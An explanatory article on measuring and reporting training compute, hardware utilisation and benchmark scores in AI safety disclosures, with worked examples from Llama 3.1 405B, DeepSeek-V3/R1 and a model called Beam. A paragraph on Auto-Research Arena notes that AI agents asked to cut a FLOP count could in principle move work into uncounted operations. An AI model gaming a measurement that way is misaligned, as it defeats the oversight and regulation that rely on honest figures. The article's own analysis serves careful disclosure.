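# Reporting training compute, throughput and benchmark scores reliably in AI safety disclosures

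## What a compute, throughput or benchmark figure measures

Developers of large AI models often report three kinds of figures in their safety documents. *Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. Governments use it to decide which developers have extra legal duties. *Throughput* is the speed at which the hardware worked. Engineers use it to plan and check training runs, and outsiders can use it to estimate training compute. A *benchmark score* is a test result, usually the percentage of questions the model answered correctly or of harmful requests it refused. It serves as evidence of what the model can do or, in safety testing, of what it will refuse to do.

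Compute, throughput and benchmark figures all depend on choices about what to count, over what period and how to average. Reports often publish the figures without stating those choices.

### Totals and speeds

Training compute is measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication in the number format that computers use for fractions. FLOP/s means operations per second. The older abbreviation "FLOPs" can mean either the total or the speed. In the discussion under a forum post titled *Avoid the abbreviation FLOPs, use FLOP or FLOP/s instead*, one researcher describes writing "FLOPs" for the total and "FLOPS" for the speed, which differ only in whether the last letter is capitalized. *(Training) Compute Thresholds* (Heim, 2024) recommends FLOP for the quantity and FLOP/s for the performance of a chip.

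ABC News' 2024 story *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* mistakenly described the American reporting threshold, a total of 10^26 operations, as a rate of 100 septillion calculations each second. An NVIDIA B300, a current data-centre chip, has a maximum speed of 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, so reaching that rate would take about 44 billion of them. A cluster of 10,000 such chips running at 40 percent of their maximum speed would reach the actual threshold in a little over four months.

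The petaflop/s-day, a common unit of compute, measures a total number of operations, although its name looks like a speed. It equals the operations a machine performs in one day at 10^15 operations per second, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP.

### Counting from the model

A language model contains a large set of numbers, its *parameters* or *weights*, which turn text into a prediction of the next *token* (a word or piece of a word). Training consists of running the model on text, measuring how wrong its predictions are, and adjusting the weights. Nearly all the arithmetic is matrix multiplication, so it is easy to count.

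Going forward through the model, each weight multiplies one incoming number, and the chip adds the product to a running sum. That makes two operations per weight per token. Then comes the backward pass, which works out how each weight contributed to the error. Every layer now needs two results: how the error would change if its weights changed, and how it would change if the layer's inputs changed. The second is what the chip hands back to the layer before. Each result takes a matrix multiplication as large as the forward one, so the backward pass costs four operations per weight per token. The sum is six:

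training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) set out this rule, which researchers still use. *ScAn-Bench* (2026) explains the factor of 6 in the same way. Adjusting the weights also takes arithmetic, but only once per large batch of tokens, so it adds a negligible amount per token.

The rule is an approximation. Kaplan and colleagues left out the input embedding, a table in which the computer looks up each token without multiplying anything, and part of *attention*, the step that compares each token with the others in its context. The compute needed for those comparisons grows with the length of the text. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, gives the ratio of this attention compute to the rest as T / 8D for a typical design, where T is the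 text length in tokens and D is the model's width (how many numbers represent each token). With a width of about 8,000, texts of 8,000 tokens add an eighth to the total, and texts of 64,000 tokens double it.

A larger error comes from counting the wrong parameters. Many current models are *mixtures of experts*, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel blocks. For these models, the rule needs the number of *active* parameters, those used for a given token. Beam, an open-weight model, has 501.3 billion parameters, of which 23.4 billion are active. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 23.8 trillion tokens of pretraining, the long first phase of learning from general text. With active parameters, the rule yields 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using the total parameter count would give 7.2 × 10^25, about 21 times too high, and would wrongly place the model above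 the 10^25 threshold in European Union law.

### Counting from the hardware

An outsider may not know the parameters or the tokens but may know something about the chips. The second rule starts there:

training compute ≈ chips × seconds × peak rate × utilisation

The peak rate is the maker's stated maximum in FLOP/s, and utilisation is the fraction of it that the training run achieved.

Suppose a laboratory trained a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens. The first rule gives 6 × 10^9 × (2 × 10^10) = 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. The laboratory used 8 chips with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s each, for 37,500 seconds (about ten and a half hours), at 40 percent utilisation. The second rule gives 8 × 37,500 × 10^15 × 0.4, which is also 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. The throughput was about 533,000 tokens per second, or 67,000 per chip.

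The agreement may not confirm either figure, because the 40 percent utilisation is usually calculated using the first rule. An engineer multiplies the tokens processed per second by the operations each token requires, then divides by the peak. The two rules then have to match, and EleutherAI's *Transformer Math* writes them as a single equation. Their agreement is an independent check only when the utilisation comes from another source, such as counters on the chip. An outsider often has to assume the utilisation. *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, from the research group Epoch AI, suggests 30 percent for large language models, which here would give 9 × 10^19, a quarter too low. If the outsider also knew only that the laboratory had booked the chips for twelve hours, the estimate would rise to 1.04 × 10^20, because the two errors would partly cancel without anyone noticing.

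### Utilisation

Model FLOPs utilisation, or MFU, is the arithmetic that the model requires divided by what the chips could have done at peak rate in the same time. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) takes this calculation from the 2022 paper on Google's PaLM model. MFU differs from the "GPU utilization" that monitoring tools display, which is the share of time a chip is running anything at all. Enskat and Wiesner (2026), in *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power*, measured both on six kinds of chip. As they raised the number of texts per step from 1 to 128, MFU rose from around 1 percent to between 28 and 44 percent. On one of the chips, AMD's MI210, the monitoring tool showed 100 percent throughout.

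MFU stays below 100 percent because the peak rate assumes a chip that does only matrix multiplication, on every cycle, at its highest clock speed. Real chips wait for data from memory and results from other chips, and they slow down under load. The peak of NVIDIA's H100 is the product of 132 processing units, 4,096 operations per unit per cycle and 1,830 million cycles per second, or 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s. Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (*Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, 2026) ran one large matrix multiplication continuously on an H100. Heat and power limits held the clock to an average of 1,352 million cycles per second, which alone caps the chip at about 74 percent of its peak. Across 608 real training jobs, they found a mean of 25 percent.

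Papers also differ in the peak speed they use as the denominator. Chips run faster on numbers with fewer bits. NVIDIA's B200 peaks at 2,250 × 10^12 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic and at 4,500 × 10^12 in 8-bit. *ATTUNE* (2026) divides by the peak for the format in use. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) divides by the 16-bit peak even for 8-bit runs, and labels the figure accordingly. An 8-bit run that achieves 900 × 10^12 FLOP/s on a B200 is therefore at 20 percent of peak by the first convention and 40 percent by the second. Both are legitimate, but a reader who converts a percentage back into operations has to use the same peak as the paper.

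The numerator of MFU usually excludes *recomputation*, the repetition of forward calculations to save memory. A run that repeats the whole forward pass executes about eight operations per weight per token, but only six count toward MFU.

Then there is the question of which seconds count. *RSIBench-Infra* (2026), a test of how well AI agents can speed up such systems, starts its clock only after start-up, model loading and warm-up. That is sensible for comparing two pieces of software and wrong for estimating the compute of a whole run. Reflection AI reports 21 percent utilisation for Beam's pretraining in steady operation and 18 percent averaged over all executed steps, because the system took time to regain speed after each of 103 restarts. Only 77 percent of the 21.9 days went into steps that survived into the final model. The rest went on failures, restarts, lost progress and other uses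 of the cluster. With 6,144 chips and a peak of 2,250 × 10^12 FLOP/s, the hardware rule gives quite different totals depending on which of these figures a reader picks up:

| Utilisation | Time counted | Pretraining compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 21% (steady operation) | all 21.9 days | 5.5 × 10^24 |
| 18% (all executed steps) | all 21.9 days | 4.7 × 10^24 |
| 18% (all executed steps) | 77% of 21.9 days | 3.6 × 10^24 |
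| *For comparison: 6 × active parameters × tokens* | | 3.3 × 10^24 |

The third row is within about 8 percent of the count from the model, and rounding in the published percentages explains part of the difference. The first row is 64 percent too high, even though every number in it appears in the developer's own report.

None of the four rows covers all of Beam's training. After pretraining, Reflection AI ran four weeks of *reinforcement learning*, in which a model generates answers and learns from their grades, on about 10,500 chips. If all the chips ran the whole time, that phase took about 7 million chip-hours, compared with 3.2 million for pretraining.

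### Systematic error and random variation

A *systematic* error comes from measuring the wrong thing, and it pushes every measurement the same way. One job in the study by Pedersen and colleagues reported 54 percent utilisation, seemingly among the best in the company's fleet, but counters on the chips showed 26 percent. The training software calculated operations as if the model's experts worked on lists of 2,048 numbers. The model first compressed those lists to 512, so the software overstated the operations roughly threefold. Repeated runs could all have reported about 54 percent.

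*Random* variation is the scatter between repeated measurements of the same thing. The counters that revealed the mistake are subject to it because they sample a clock speed that fluctuates. In a 30-day training run, the correlation between their individual readings and the software's utilisation figure was only 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement. Averaging the readings over each job cancelled out the fluctuations and raised the correlation to 0.98. Averaging repeated measurements reduces random error but doesn't correct the other kind.

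It is not always obvious which kind one has. *Metronome* (2026), a paper on systems that serve AI models to users in real time, tested a server with increasing numbers of simultaneous users. Capacity seemed to collapse at 128 to 160 users, but the collapse disappeared when the researchers started a fresh server process for each measurement. It had come from leftovers that built up over earlier measurements and from an unrelated job that interfered with the last ones. Repeating the test in the same order could have produced the same false collapse. *ATTUNE* guards against this by running old and new configurations in a shuffled, interleaved order, so that slow drift affects both similarly.

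Benchmark scores have both random and systematic errors. A language model usually picks its words with some randomness, so its score changes from run to run. A wrong answer key shifts the score equally in every run.

### Five runs of one test

Suppose a model takes the same test five times and scores 62, 64, 65, 66 and 73 percent. The *mean*, the sum divided by five, is 66. The *median*, the middle value, is 65. The *minimum* is 62. If the best run had scored 93 instead, the mean would have risen to 70 and the median would still be 65. The minimum is a natural choice when the worst case matters, but it tends to fall as the number of runs grows, so it is comparable only between models with the same number of runs.

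The *standard error* is the typical distance between the mean of a few runs and the mean that endless runs would give. Suppose five scores differ from their mean by −4, −2, −1, 0 and 7. The squares of these differences add up to 70. Dividing by one less than the number of runs gives 17.5, and the square root of that is 4.18. This is the standard deviation, which measures the spread of single runs. Dividing it by the square root of the number of runs gives a standard error of 1.87. Because of this square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many runs.

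A 95 percent *confidence interval* comes from a procedure that captures the true value in 95 of 100 repetitions. With many measurements, it extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the mean. Enskat and Wiesner took at least 50 samples per configuration and stopped when the interval's half-width fell within 5 percent of the mean or when they had 500 samples. Five runs give only a rough estimate of the spread, so the multiplier rises to 2.78 and the interval runs from 60.8 to 71.2. A developer who published only the best run, 73, would be reporting a score above the entire interval. The interval accounts only for random variation, so if the answer key is wrong, the interval will be centred on the wrong value.

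### What the figures are for

How much error is tolerable depends on how the reader wants to use the number. *Please Report Your Compute*, an opinion article in the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery, gives reasons for disclosure including reproducing results, comparing models, anticipating new capabilities and regulation. It also found that none of the prize-winning papers at three leading AI conferences in 2021 stated their compute unambiguously.

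A compute figure used to decide whether a law applies only has to show which side of a threshold a model falls on. Heim sees such thresholds as a first trigger for closer scrutiny and argues that exact accuracy is not critical, because training compute grows by orders of magnitude. He thinks it matters more to agree on what to include, such as later fine-tuning. He seems right about accuracy for most models. A twofold error would not push Beam's pretraining above the 10^25 threshold, but a 12 percent error would push a model at 9 × 10^24 above it.

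If every developer undercounts compute by 30 percent, the growth rate is still correct, but an error that changes over time distorts it. According to the opinion article, training compute has doubled every six months in the deep-learning era. At that pace, if developers all switched from counting six operations per weight to eight by including recomputation, the change would look like two and a half months of growth.

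When two models are compared, an error that affects both equally largely cancels, and random variation becomes the main concern. Means of 66 and 68 percent, each with a standard error of 1.9, do not show that one model is better.

A claim that a model is safe rests on the level of the score itself. Reflection AI reports that Beam refuses harmful requests or steers away from them 88.9 percent of the time, averaged over conversation turns and categories of harm. With ten categories, that average could come from 88.9 percent in each, or from 95 percent in nine and 34 percent in the tenth. If the tenth were biological weapons, the average would be the wrong figure to publish.

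## Llama 3.1 405B: one training run counted two ways

Few developers publish enough to calculate a training run's compute both from the model and from the hardware. Meta did so for Llama 3.1 405B, a language model it released in July 2024 with weights anyone can download. Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-405B* page ranks it 169th of 248 models on a scale that combines many benchmarks, down from second of 67 at release. It is still a good test case because it is *dense*, meaning that every token uses every parameter, so nobody has to decide which ones to count.

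*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), by Meta's Llama Team, reports a model with 405 billion parameters, 15.6 trillion tokens of pretraining text and a total of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. It reports chip utilisation of 38 to 43 percent, depending on the stage. The chip-hours are in Meta's model card, a short description released with the weights. The copy on Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* page lists 30.84 million NVIDIA H100 hours for the 405B model and defines this as the total GPU time required for training.

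### The two counts

The count from the model is

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) = 3.79 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta's published total agrees to two digits, but this is weak confirmation because Meta probably used the same formula. The paper gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP both as the compute used and as the budget Meta used to choose the model's size, so the figure may never have been a measurement. The budget calculation doesn't fit the formula exactly. For that budget, Meta's analysis suggested 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, which would take 3.99 × 10^25 FLOP by the formula.

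For the count from the hardware, 30.84 million hours are 1.11 × 10^11 seconds. With the H100's 16-bit peak and a utilisation of 40 percent, near the middle of Meta's range, the total is

(1.11 × 10^11) × (989 × 10^12) × 0.40 = 4.39 × 10^25 FLOP

This is 16 percent more than the count from the model. The gap remains across Meta's utilisation range, since 38 percent gives 4.17 × 10^25 FLOP and 43 percent gives 4.72 × 10^25. An outsider without Meta's utilisation figures would be much less certain. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its database of models, gives 30 to 50 percent as typical for large runs, which would put Llama between 3.3 and 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP. For this reason, Epoch AI prefers to count from the model when it can.

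Both counts are above the European Union's threshold of 10^25 and below the American threshold of 10^26, and they differ by less than the error margin the EU accepts.

### Hours in which the model was not learning

Meta's utilisation figures cover only the time chips spend on training steps, while the hours also include time when Meta had the chips reserved but the model was not learning. Over one 54-day period the training job stopped 466 times, about once every 2.8 hours. Meta planned 47 of these stops, for maintenance or to change settings. The other 419 were unexpected, and Meta attributed about 78 percent of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. The chips work in lockstep, so a single failure can force the whole job to restart.

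Even so, Meta reports that more than 90 percent of the elapsed time went into useful training. Over 54 days, that means an average of less than 17 minutes lost per stop. If exactly 90 percent of the chip-hours were useful, the hardware count would fall to 3.95 × 10^25, only 4 percent above the formula. If 95 percent were useful, it would be 4.17 × 10^25. Meta's figure is only a lower bound, so lost time may leave a good part of the gap unexplained.

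Some of the hours may come from work outside pretraining. After pretraining, Meta put the model through six rounds of training on conversations and on human preferences between answers. To collect data for these rounds, it had a model write 10 to 30 answers to each prompt and kept the best. This work took chip time but added nothing to the 15.6 trillion tokens. The model card's definition leaves it unclear whether the hours include this work or the time that spare chips sat idle.

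Recomputation can't explain the difference. Meta's engineers saved enough memory to train on sequences of 8,192 tokens, the length used for most of the run, without repeating any forward calculations. Utilisation figures of this kind exclude repeated calculations anyway.

### The attention that the formula omits

The formula leaves out attention's comparisons between tokens. In every layer, the model first computes how relevant each other token is, and then mixes the tokens' contents in those proportions. Going forward, each of these two operations takes 2 × context × width FLOP per token, where the context is the length of the text. With the backward pass at twice the forward cost, the total is 12 × layers × context × width. Llama has 126 layers and a width of 16,384:

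12 × 126 × 8,192 × 16,384 = 2.03 × 10^11 FLOP per token

The weights account for 6 × 405 billion, or 2.43 × 10^12, FLOP per token. Attention adds about 8 percent, bringing the model-based count to 4.11 × 10^25 FLOP. The shortcut T / 8D gives 6 percent because it assumes a typical design, and Llama's layers have fewer weights for their width.

The 8 percent figure includes every pair of positions in the text. But a model that learns to predict the next token can use only earlier ones, so a *mask* blocks half of the pairs. Without them, attention adds about 4 percent and the total is 3.95 × 10^25. Meta also blocked attention between unrelated documents within the same text, so training strictly required even less arithmetic. These blocks reduce the chip's work only if the software skips the blocked pairs instead of computing them and discarding the results.

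Attention matters for the comparison only if Meta's utilisation figure includes it, and the figures for different text lengths suggest that it does. Late in pretraining, Meta trained on texts of up to 131,072 tokens, where attention takes 16 times as much arithmetic per token as on the shorter texts used earlier. Reported utilisation fell only from 41 to 38 percent. If the 38 percent covered only the weights, adding attention would bring the chips' real rate to about 63 percent of peak with half the token pairs counted, or 89 percent with all of them. Neither is believable, because the real rate on short texts was in the low forties. The hardware count therefore almost certainly includes attention, and the fair comparison is with 3.95 or 4.11 × 10^25.

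Meta also used about 800 billion tokens to lengthen the context in six stages. One passage of the paper describes training on 15.6 trillion tokens at the standard length, *followed by* the long-context training, which suggests that the 15.6 trillion excludes the 800 billion. If so, the long-context tokens add 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP for the weights and up to 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP for attention, counting half the token pairs.

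| What the count includes | FLOP |
|---|---|
| 6 × parameters × tokens | 3.79 × 10^25 |
| The same, plus attention without masked pairs | 3.95 × 10^25 |
| The same, plus attention with all pairs | 4.11 × 10^25 |
| Attention without masked pairs, plus 800 billion extra tokens at full length | up to 4.27 × 10^25 |
| Chip-hours at 40% utilisation, 90% of the time useful | 3.95 × 10^25 |
| Chip-hours at 40% utilisation, all of the time useful | 4.39 × 10^25 |

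The second and fifth rows agree to three digits, but the match is less meaningful than it looks because the fifth row assumes the lowest share of useful time that Meta's statement allows. If Meta counted all the pairs, the two methods would agree at about 94 percent useful time, which fits "more than 90 percent" better. If the 800 billion tokens were extra, the share would be higher still. The possible explanations add up to more than the gap, so we can't tell from the published numbers how much each contributed.

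### Speed at one moment and speed over the run

Meta's utilisation range comes from three measurements. With 8,192 chips, each chip achieved 430 × 10^12 FLOP/s. With 16,384 chips, this fell to 400 × 10^12 because Meta kept the number of tokens per step constant, so each group of chips had a smaller share of them. On the longest texts, it was 380 × 10^12. All three measurements are for steps of 16 million tokens. Meta used smaller steps for the first 2.87 trillion tokens, or 18 percent of the total, so none of the measurements covers that period.

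Meta also saw throughput vary by 1 to 2 percent with the time of day, which it attributes to higher midday temperatures affecting the chips' clock speeds. A reading taken at night would slightly overstate the average, but the error is small compared with the effect of the interruptions.

Dividing the formula's total by all the chip-seconds gives an average of 341 × 10^12 FLOP/s, or 35 percent of peak. Counting attention as well, but without the masked pairs, raises the average to 36 percent. Both averages are below the lowest of the three readings.

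Utilisation measured in a short benchmark can be misleading when applied to a full training run. NVIDIA's *Llama 3.1 405B 25.02 (DGXC Benchmarking)* (2025) provides scripts that train the same model design on synthetic data for 50 steps. NVIDIA takes the speed from the last step because early steps fluctuate a lot. On 2,304 H100s, it lists a utilisation of 54 percent in 16-bit arithmetic. Combining this with Meta's chip-hours would give 5.95 × 10^25 FLOP, 57 percent above the formula's estimate.

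Some of this comes from NVIDIA's way of counting, which gives 2.17 × 10^16 FLOP for a text of 8,192 tokens, about 9 percent more than the formula. Nearly all of the excess comes from counting attention between every pair of tokens. Another 1 percent or so comes from the number of key/value heads, which hold part of each layer's attention weights. NVIDIA's calculation uses 16, while Meta's model has 8.

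Tokens per second don't depend on such conventions. NVIDIA's test processed about 202 tokens per second per chip, while Meta's whole run averaged about 140 if all its chip-hours went into training on the 15.6 trillion tokens. So most of the difference is real. NVIDIA used a seventh as many chips, and its test lasted only 50 steps, which left little time for failures.

The gap varies between runs, so Llama's 16 percent cannot serve as a standard correction. For Reflection AI's Beam, using the steady utilisation of 21 percent overstates pretraining compute by 64 percent, because utilisation averaged only about 13 percent over the whole run. Beam's gap is easier to explain, though, because Reflection AI also published the slower average speed and the share of time lost, while Meta gave only a lower bound for useful time and separate readings for utilisation.

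### Counting tools that disagree

Software that counts operations automatically can leave out the same ones as the formula. In *Towards Reliable Scaling Laws for Tabular Foundation Models*, Hog, Mallik and colleagues (2026) trained more than 6,000 small models that make predictions from tables of data, and compared them at equal amounts of compute. They found that calflops, the software they had used to count operations, left out attention's comparison and mixing steps, so they recounted the affected runs with their own formula. The new counts moved earlier test results away from the compute levels the researchers had intended. Where no result lay within 2.3 percent of a level, they estimated one from the results on either side, or dropped the point if those were too far apart.

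Leaving out attention lowers the compute count by 4 or 8 percent in Llama's main stage, but it can lower the count far more in these small models. For a table of 400 rows, half of them labelled, and 17 columns, the formula of Hog and colleagues implies that attention adds about 45 percent to the other arithmetic in the layers of a model with a width of 64, and about 180 percent at a width of 16. A tool checked only on a large language model could therefore seem accurate and still distort a comparison between small models.

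Researchers also disagree about whether to count the input embedding and the output layer, which connect a model to its vocabulary. *Looped Uniform Diffusion Language Models* (Utpala, Lai and colleagues, 2026) calculates the compute needed to train a model with 170 million parameters on one text of 1,024 tokens. The "Chinchilla" convention, which counts all parameters, gives 1,112 billion FLOP. The "Kaplan" convention, which leaves out both vocabulary layers, gives 638 billion. Multiplying six by parameters and tokens gives 1,042 billion. In Llama 3.1 405B, the two layers hold only about 1 percent of the parameters, so the choice barely changes the total.

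The choice of convention can also change the result of a comparison. Utpala and colleagues tested a design that passes each text through some of its layers several times. The extra passes add the same amount of compute under both conventions, but Kaplan counts less compute for an ordinary training step, so the relative increase is larger. With the number of passes drawn evenly from 1 to 12, a training step of the new design uses 1.53 times as much compute as an ordinary step under Chinchilla and 1.92 times as much under Kaplan. On one dataset, the paper reports a saving of up to 2.8 times in training compute, using Chinchilla. Under Kaplan, the saving for the same runs would be about 2.2 or 2.3 times. The paper gives training curves under both conventions, so readers can check this.

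The factor of 6 is also adjustable. *Hugging Carbon* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2026), which estimates the carbon emissions of thousands of models, puts it between 5 and 8 for models that process text. For Llama, that gives a range of 3.2 to 5.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is much wider than the gap between Meta's two counts. The paper uses 6, assumes 45 percent utilisation for H100s, and adds a separate allowance for restarts, debugging and warm-up. Its estimate of Llama's emissions is 8,176 tonnes, 8 percent below the 8,930 that Meta disclosed. That is a respectable result for emissions but poor evidence about compute, because the estimate also depends on assumptions about power, cooling and the electricity supply, and errors in these can cancel.

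Exclusions that are normally harmless may matter more when someone has a reason to lower the count. In *Auto-Research Arena*, Chen, Ge and colleagues (2026) had AI agents redesign a small language model, and one task was to reduce its training FLOP per token. Their counter includes matrix multiplication and attention but leaves out weight updates, normalization and operations on single numbers. The agents reduced the count from 239 million FLOP per token to as few as 52 million. An agent could in principle do this partly by moving work into the uncounted operations. The benchmark limits this by allowing each model only ten minutes of training, since uncounted operations still take time. A legal threshold on total compute has no such time limit, and a developer just above the threshold would have a similar reason to choose the counter with the most exclusions.

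## DeepSeek-V3 and R1: which work and which precision are counted

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model, in 16-bit arithmetic and mostly on ordinary text. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese developer DeepSeek released in December 2024, is instead a mixture of experts trained largely in 8-bit arithmetic. DeepSeek-R1, from January 2025, is a version of V3 trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before it answers. Newer models outperformed both long ago, but few developers have published as much about their training.

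The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model with 671 billion parameters, of which each token uses 37 billion, pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. Pretraining took 2.664 million GPU-hours on NVIDIA H800 chips. Another 119,000 went into teaching the model to handle longer texts and 5,000 into post-training, for a total of 2.788 million. The H800 is a version of the H100 that NVIDIA made to comply with export rules. According to SemiAnalysis, it has the same computing power as the H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly.

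### Active and total parameters

Nearly all of V3's parameters belong to experts that most tokens skip. In January 2025, Epoch AI calculated from the published design that these experts hold about 654 billion parameters. There are 256 of them in each of 58 layers, and each has three matrices of 2,048 × 7,168 parameters. A token uses 8 of the 256 experts in each layer, or about 20 billion of these parameters. It also uses the 17 billion parameters outside these experts, for a total of 37 billion.

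As with Beam, the formula takes the active parameters:

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Counting all 671 billion parameters would give 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 18 times too high. V3 would then seem to have needed more compute than Llama 3.1 405B, although Llama used more than 11 times as much as V3.

DeepSeek's own count is a little higher than the formula's. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports about 250 billion FLOP per token, against 222 billion by the formula. At 250 billion, the whole run took 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP. The paper's speed figures show that the difference comes from attention. Each chip processed about 1,540 tokens per second, which corresponds to 385 × 10^12 FLOP/s excluding the token pairs that the mask blocks, and 432 × 10^12 including them. That is 250 and 280 billion FLOP per token, so the blocked half of the pairs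 accounts for about 30 billion. Subtracting another 30 billion from the 250 billion for the unblocked half leaves about 220 billion, close to the formula's figure.

### One run, six utilisation figures

In the 2.664 million hours, or 9.59 × 10^9 seconds, the chips could have performed 9.5 × 10^24 operations at the H800's 16-bit peak of 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s. The formula's total is 35 percent of this. But DeepSeek did much of the matrix multiplication in 8-bit arithmetic, for which the peak is twice as high and utilisation would be 17 percent. Since some of the work stayed in 16-bit, the actual maximum was between the two peaks.

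Chip makers often quote a third peak, for *sparse* arithmetic. If two of every four neighbouring weights are zero, recent NVIDIA chips can skip the zeros and work up to twice as fast. Training a large model doesn't normally produce weights in this pattern, so the doubled figure is of little use as a denominator. It is also easy to confuse with the others, because the H800's sparse 16-bit peak is the same number as its ordinary 8-bit peak. (Researchers also call V3 a sparse model because tokens skip most of its experts, but that has nothing to do with this feature of the chip.)

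Calculated utilisation also depends on the version of the chip. Epoch AI calculated 23 percent in January 2025 by assuming that DeepSeek had the slower plug-in card version of the H800. Zhao and colleagues later described the faster SXM version.

| Work counted | Peak used (10^12 FLOP/s) | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | 989 (16-bit) | 35% |
| Formula | 1,513 (8-bit, card version) | 23% |
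| Formula | 1,979 (8-bit) | 17% |
| Formula | 3,958 (8-bit, sparse) | 9% |
| Formula plus attention without masked pairs | 989 (16-bit) | 39% |
| Formula plus attention with all pairs | 989 (16-bit) | 44% |

Zhao and colleagues publish the last two figures and state both the peak and the treatment of masked pairs. A reader who missed the stated peak and applied the 44 percent to the sparse 8-bit peak instead would get 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, five times the formula's total and above the European Union's threshold. Counting operations from the model avoids this problem because each operation counts once, whatever its format. Epoch AI does not adjust for precision in its database.

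At the speed Zhao and colleagues report, 272.8 billion tokens per day, 14.8 trillion tokens take 54.2 days. Dividing DeepSeek's pretraining hours by its 2,048 chips also gives 54.2 days, which leaves no time for failures and restarts like those in the Llama and Beam runs. The total is also exactly 14.8 times the 180,000 hours that DeepSeek gives for a trillion tokens. The run may have gone unusually smoothly, or DeepSeek may have calculated the hours from the steady speed. In the second case, the hours leave out interruptions and don't provide an independent check on the compute.

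### What the $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek calculated a cost of $5.576 million by multiplying its 2.788 million GPU hours by an assumed rental price of $2 per hour. DeepSeek stated in its technical report that this figure covered only the official training run and excluded earlier research and trial runs on architectures, algorithms and data. Many people still took it as the cost of developing a leading AI model from scratch. The researcher Nathan Lambert wrote in Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* that the cited numbers were "not yet true", but added in a note that he mostly meant the public reaction, because DeepSeek had pointed out what was missing.

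Some critics suspected DeepSeek of understating the cost of the training run itself. Epoch AI found this implausible because the reported GPU-hours were, if anything, rather high for the size of the model and the amount of training text. Outsiders could check this because DeepSeek had published the parameters, tokens and GPU-hours separately, which would have been hard with only a dollar figure.

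No one outside DeepSeek knows the cost of the excluded work. SemiAnalysis estimated that the company had access to about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, shared with the investment firm High-Flyer. The training run used 2,048 chips, about 4 percent of that total, although High-Flyer also used the chips for trading. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that the final training of released models took 9.6 percent of research compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, and 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese developers. If DeepSeek's share was similar, $5.6 million of final training would imply total research compute spending of roughly $25 million to $58 million. This range is only a rough guide because the three estimates have wide error margins and cover all the models a company released in a period.

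The misreading happened again in September 2025, when *Nature* published the peer-reviewed version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its supplement lists 147,000 H800-hours, or $294,000 at the same rental price. CTV News reported this as DeepSeek's spending on training R1 and called it much lower than the figures for American rivals. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* explains that the sum comes on top of about $6 million for the base model, but its subheading says DeepSeek made R1 for $300,000. The $294,000 covers only the work of turning V3 into R1. It also excludes preparatory experiments with a 30-billion-parameter model on older chips, which DeepSeek mentions without giving hours.

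### Counting reinforcement learning

R1-Zero, an experimental model trained only by reinforcement learning, used 101,000 of the 147,000 GPU-hours. Creating training examples took another 5,000, which only some laws count. Training R1 itself took 41,000. DeepSeek says this training ran on 512 GPUs and gives its length as both about four days and roughly 80 hours. The 41,000 figure matches 80 hours, while four full days would come to 49,000 GPU-hours.

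The formula for pretraining doesn't fit this kind of training. In each step, R1-Zero received 32 questions and wrote 16 answers to each. These answers are called *rollouts*. Software graded them, mostly by checking whether the final result was correct, and DeepSeek then adjusted the weights to make the better answers in each group more likely. Writing an answer needs only the forward pass, at two operations per active parameter per token. The method also runs each answer through a *reference model*, an earlier copy that keeps the new model from drifting too far. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) counts two operations for the rollout and two for the reference model. The update takes the usual six if the software repeats the forward pass, as it normally must to get the intermediate results that the backward pass needs. Together:

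RL compute ≈ active parameters × (2 × tokens generated + 2 × tokens run through the reference model + 6 × tokens used in updates) + compute for grading

If every token goes through each stage once, the total is ten operations per parameter per token, and counting only the updates would omit 40 percent of it. The gap grows when a developer discards rollouts. If the model writes 16 answers of equal length, learns from only one and uses no reference model, each token in the update takes 32 operations per parameter for generation and 6 for the update. The usual rule would then count less than a sixth of the compute.

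The formula still leaves out attention. Epoch AI points out that V3's design makes attention require unusually heavy computation during generation. At an average length of 4,000 tokens, attention takes about as many operations as the weights do, so generation takes about four operations per parameter instead of two.

R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 512 answers per step, or 5.3 million answers in total. Epoch AI estimated from a graph in the first version of the paper that the answers averaged 4,000 tokens. At that length, the model generated 21 billion tokens. Ten operations per active parameter for each token give about 8 × 10^21 FLOP, or 0.24 percent of V3's pretraining compute. However, R1-Zero used 3.8 percent as many chip-hours as pretraining. The true average length may be higher because answers became much longer late in training, but even doubling it would leave a large gap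 between the two percentages.

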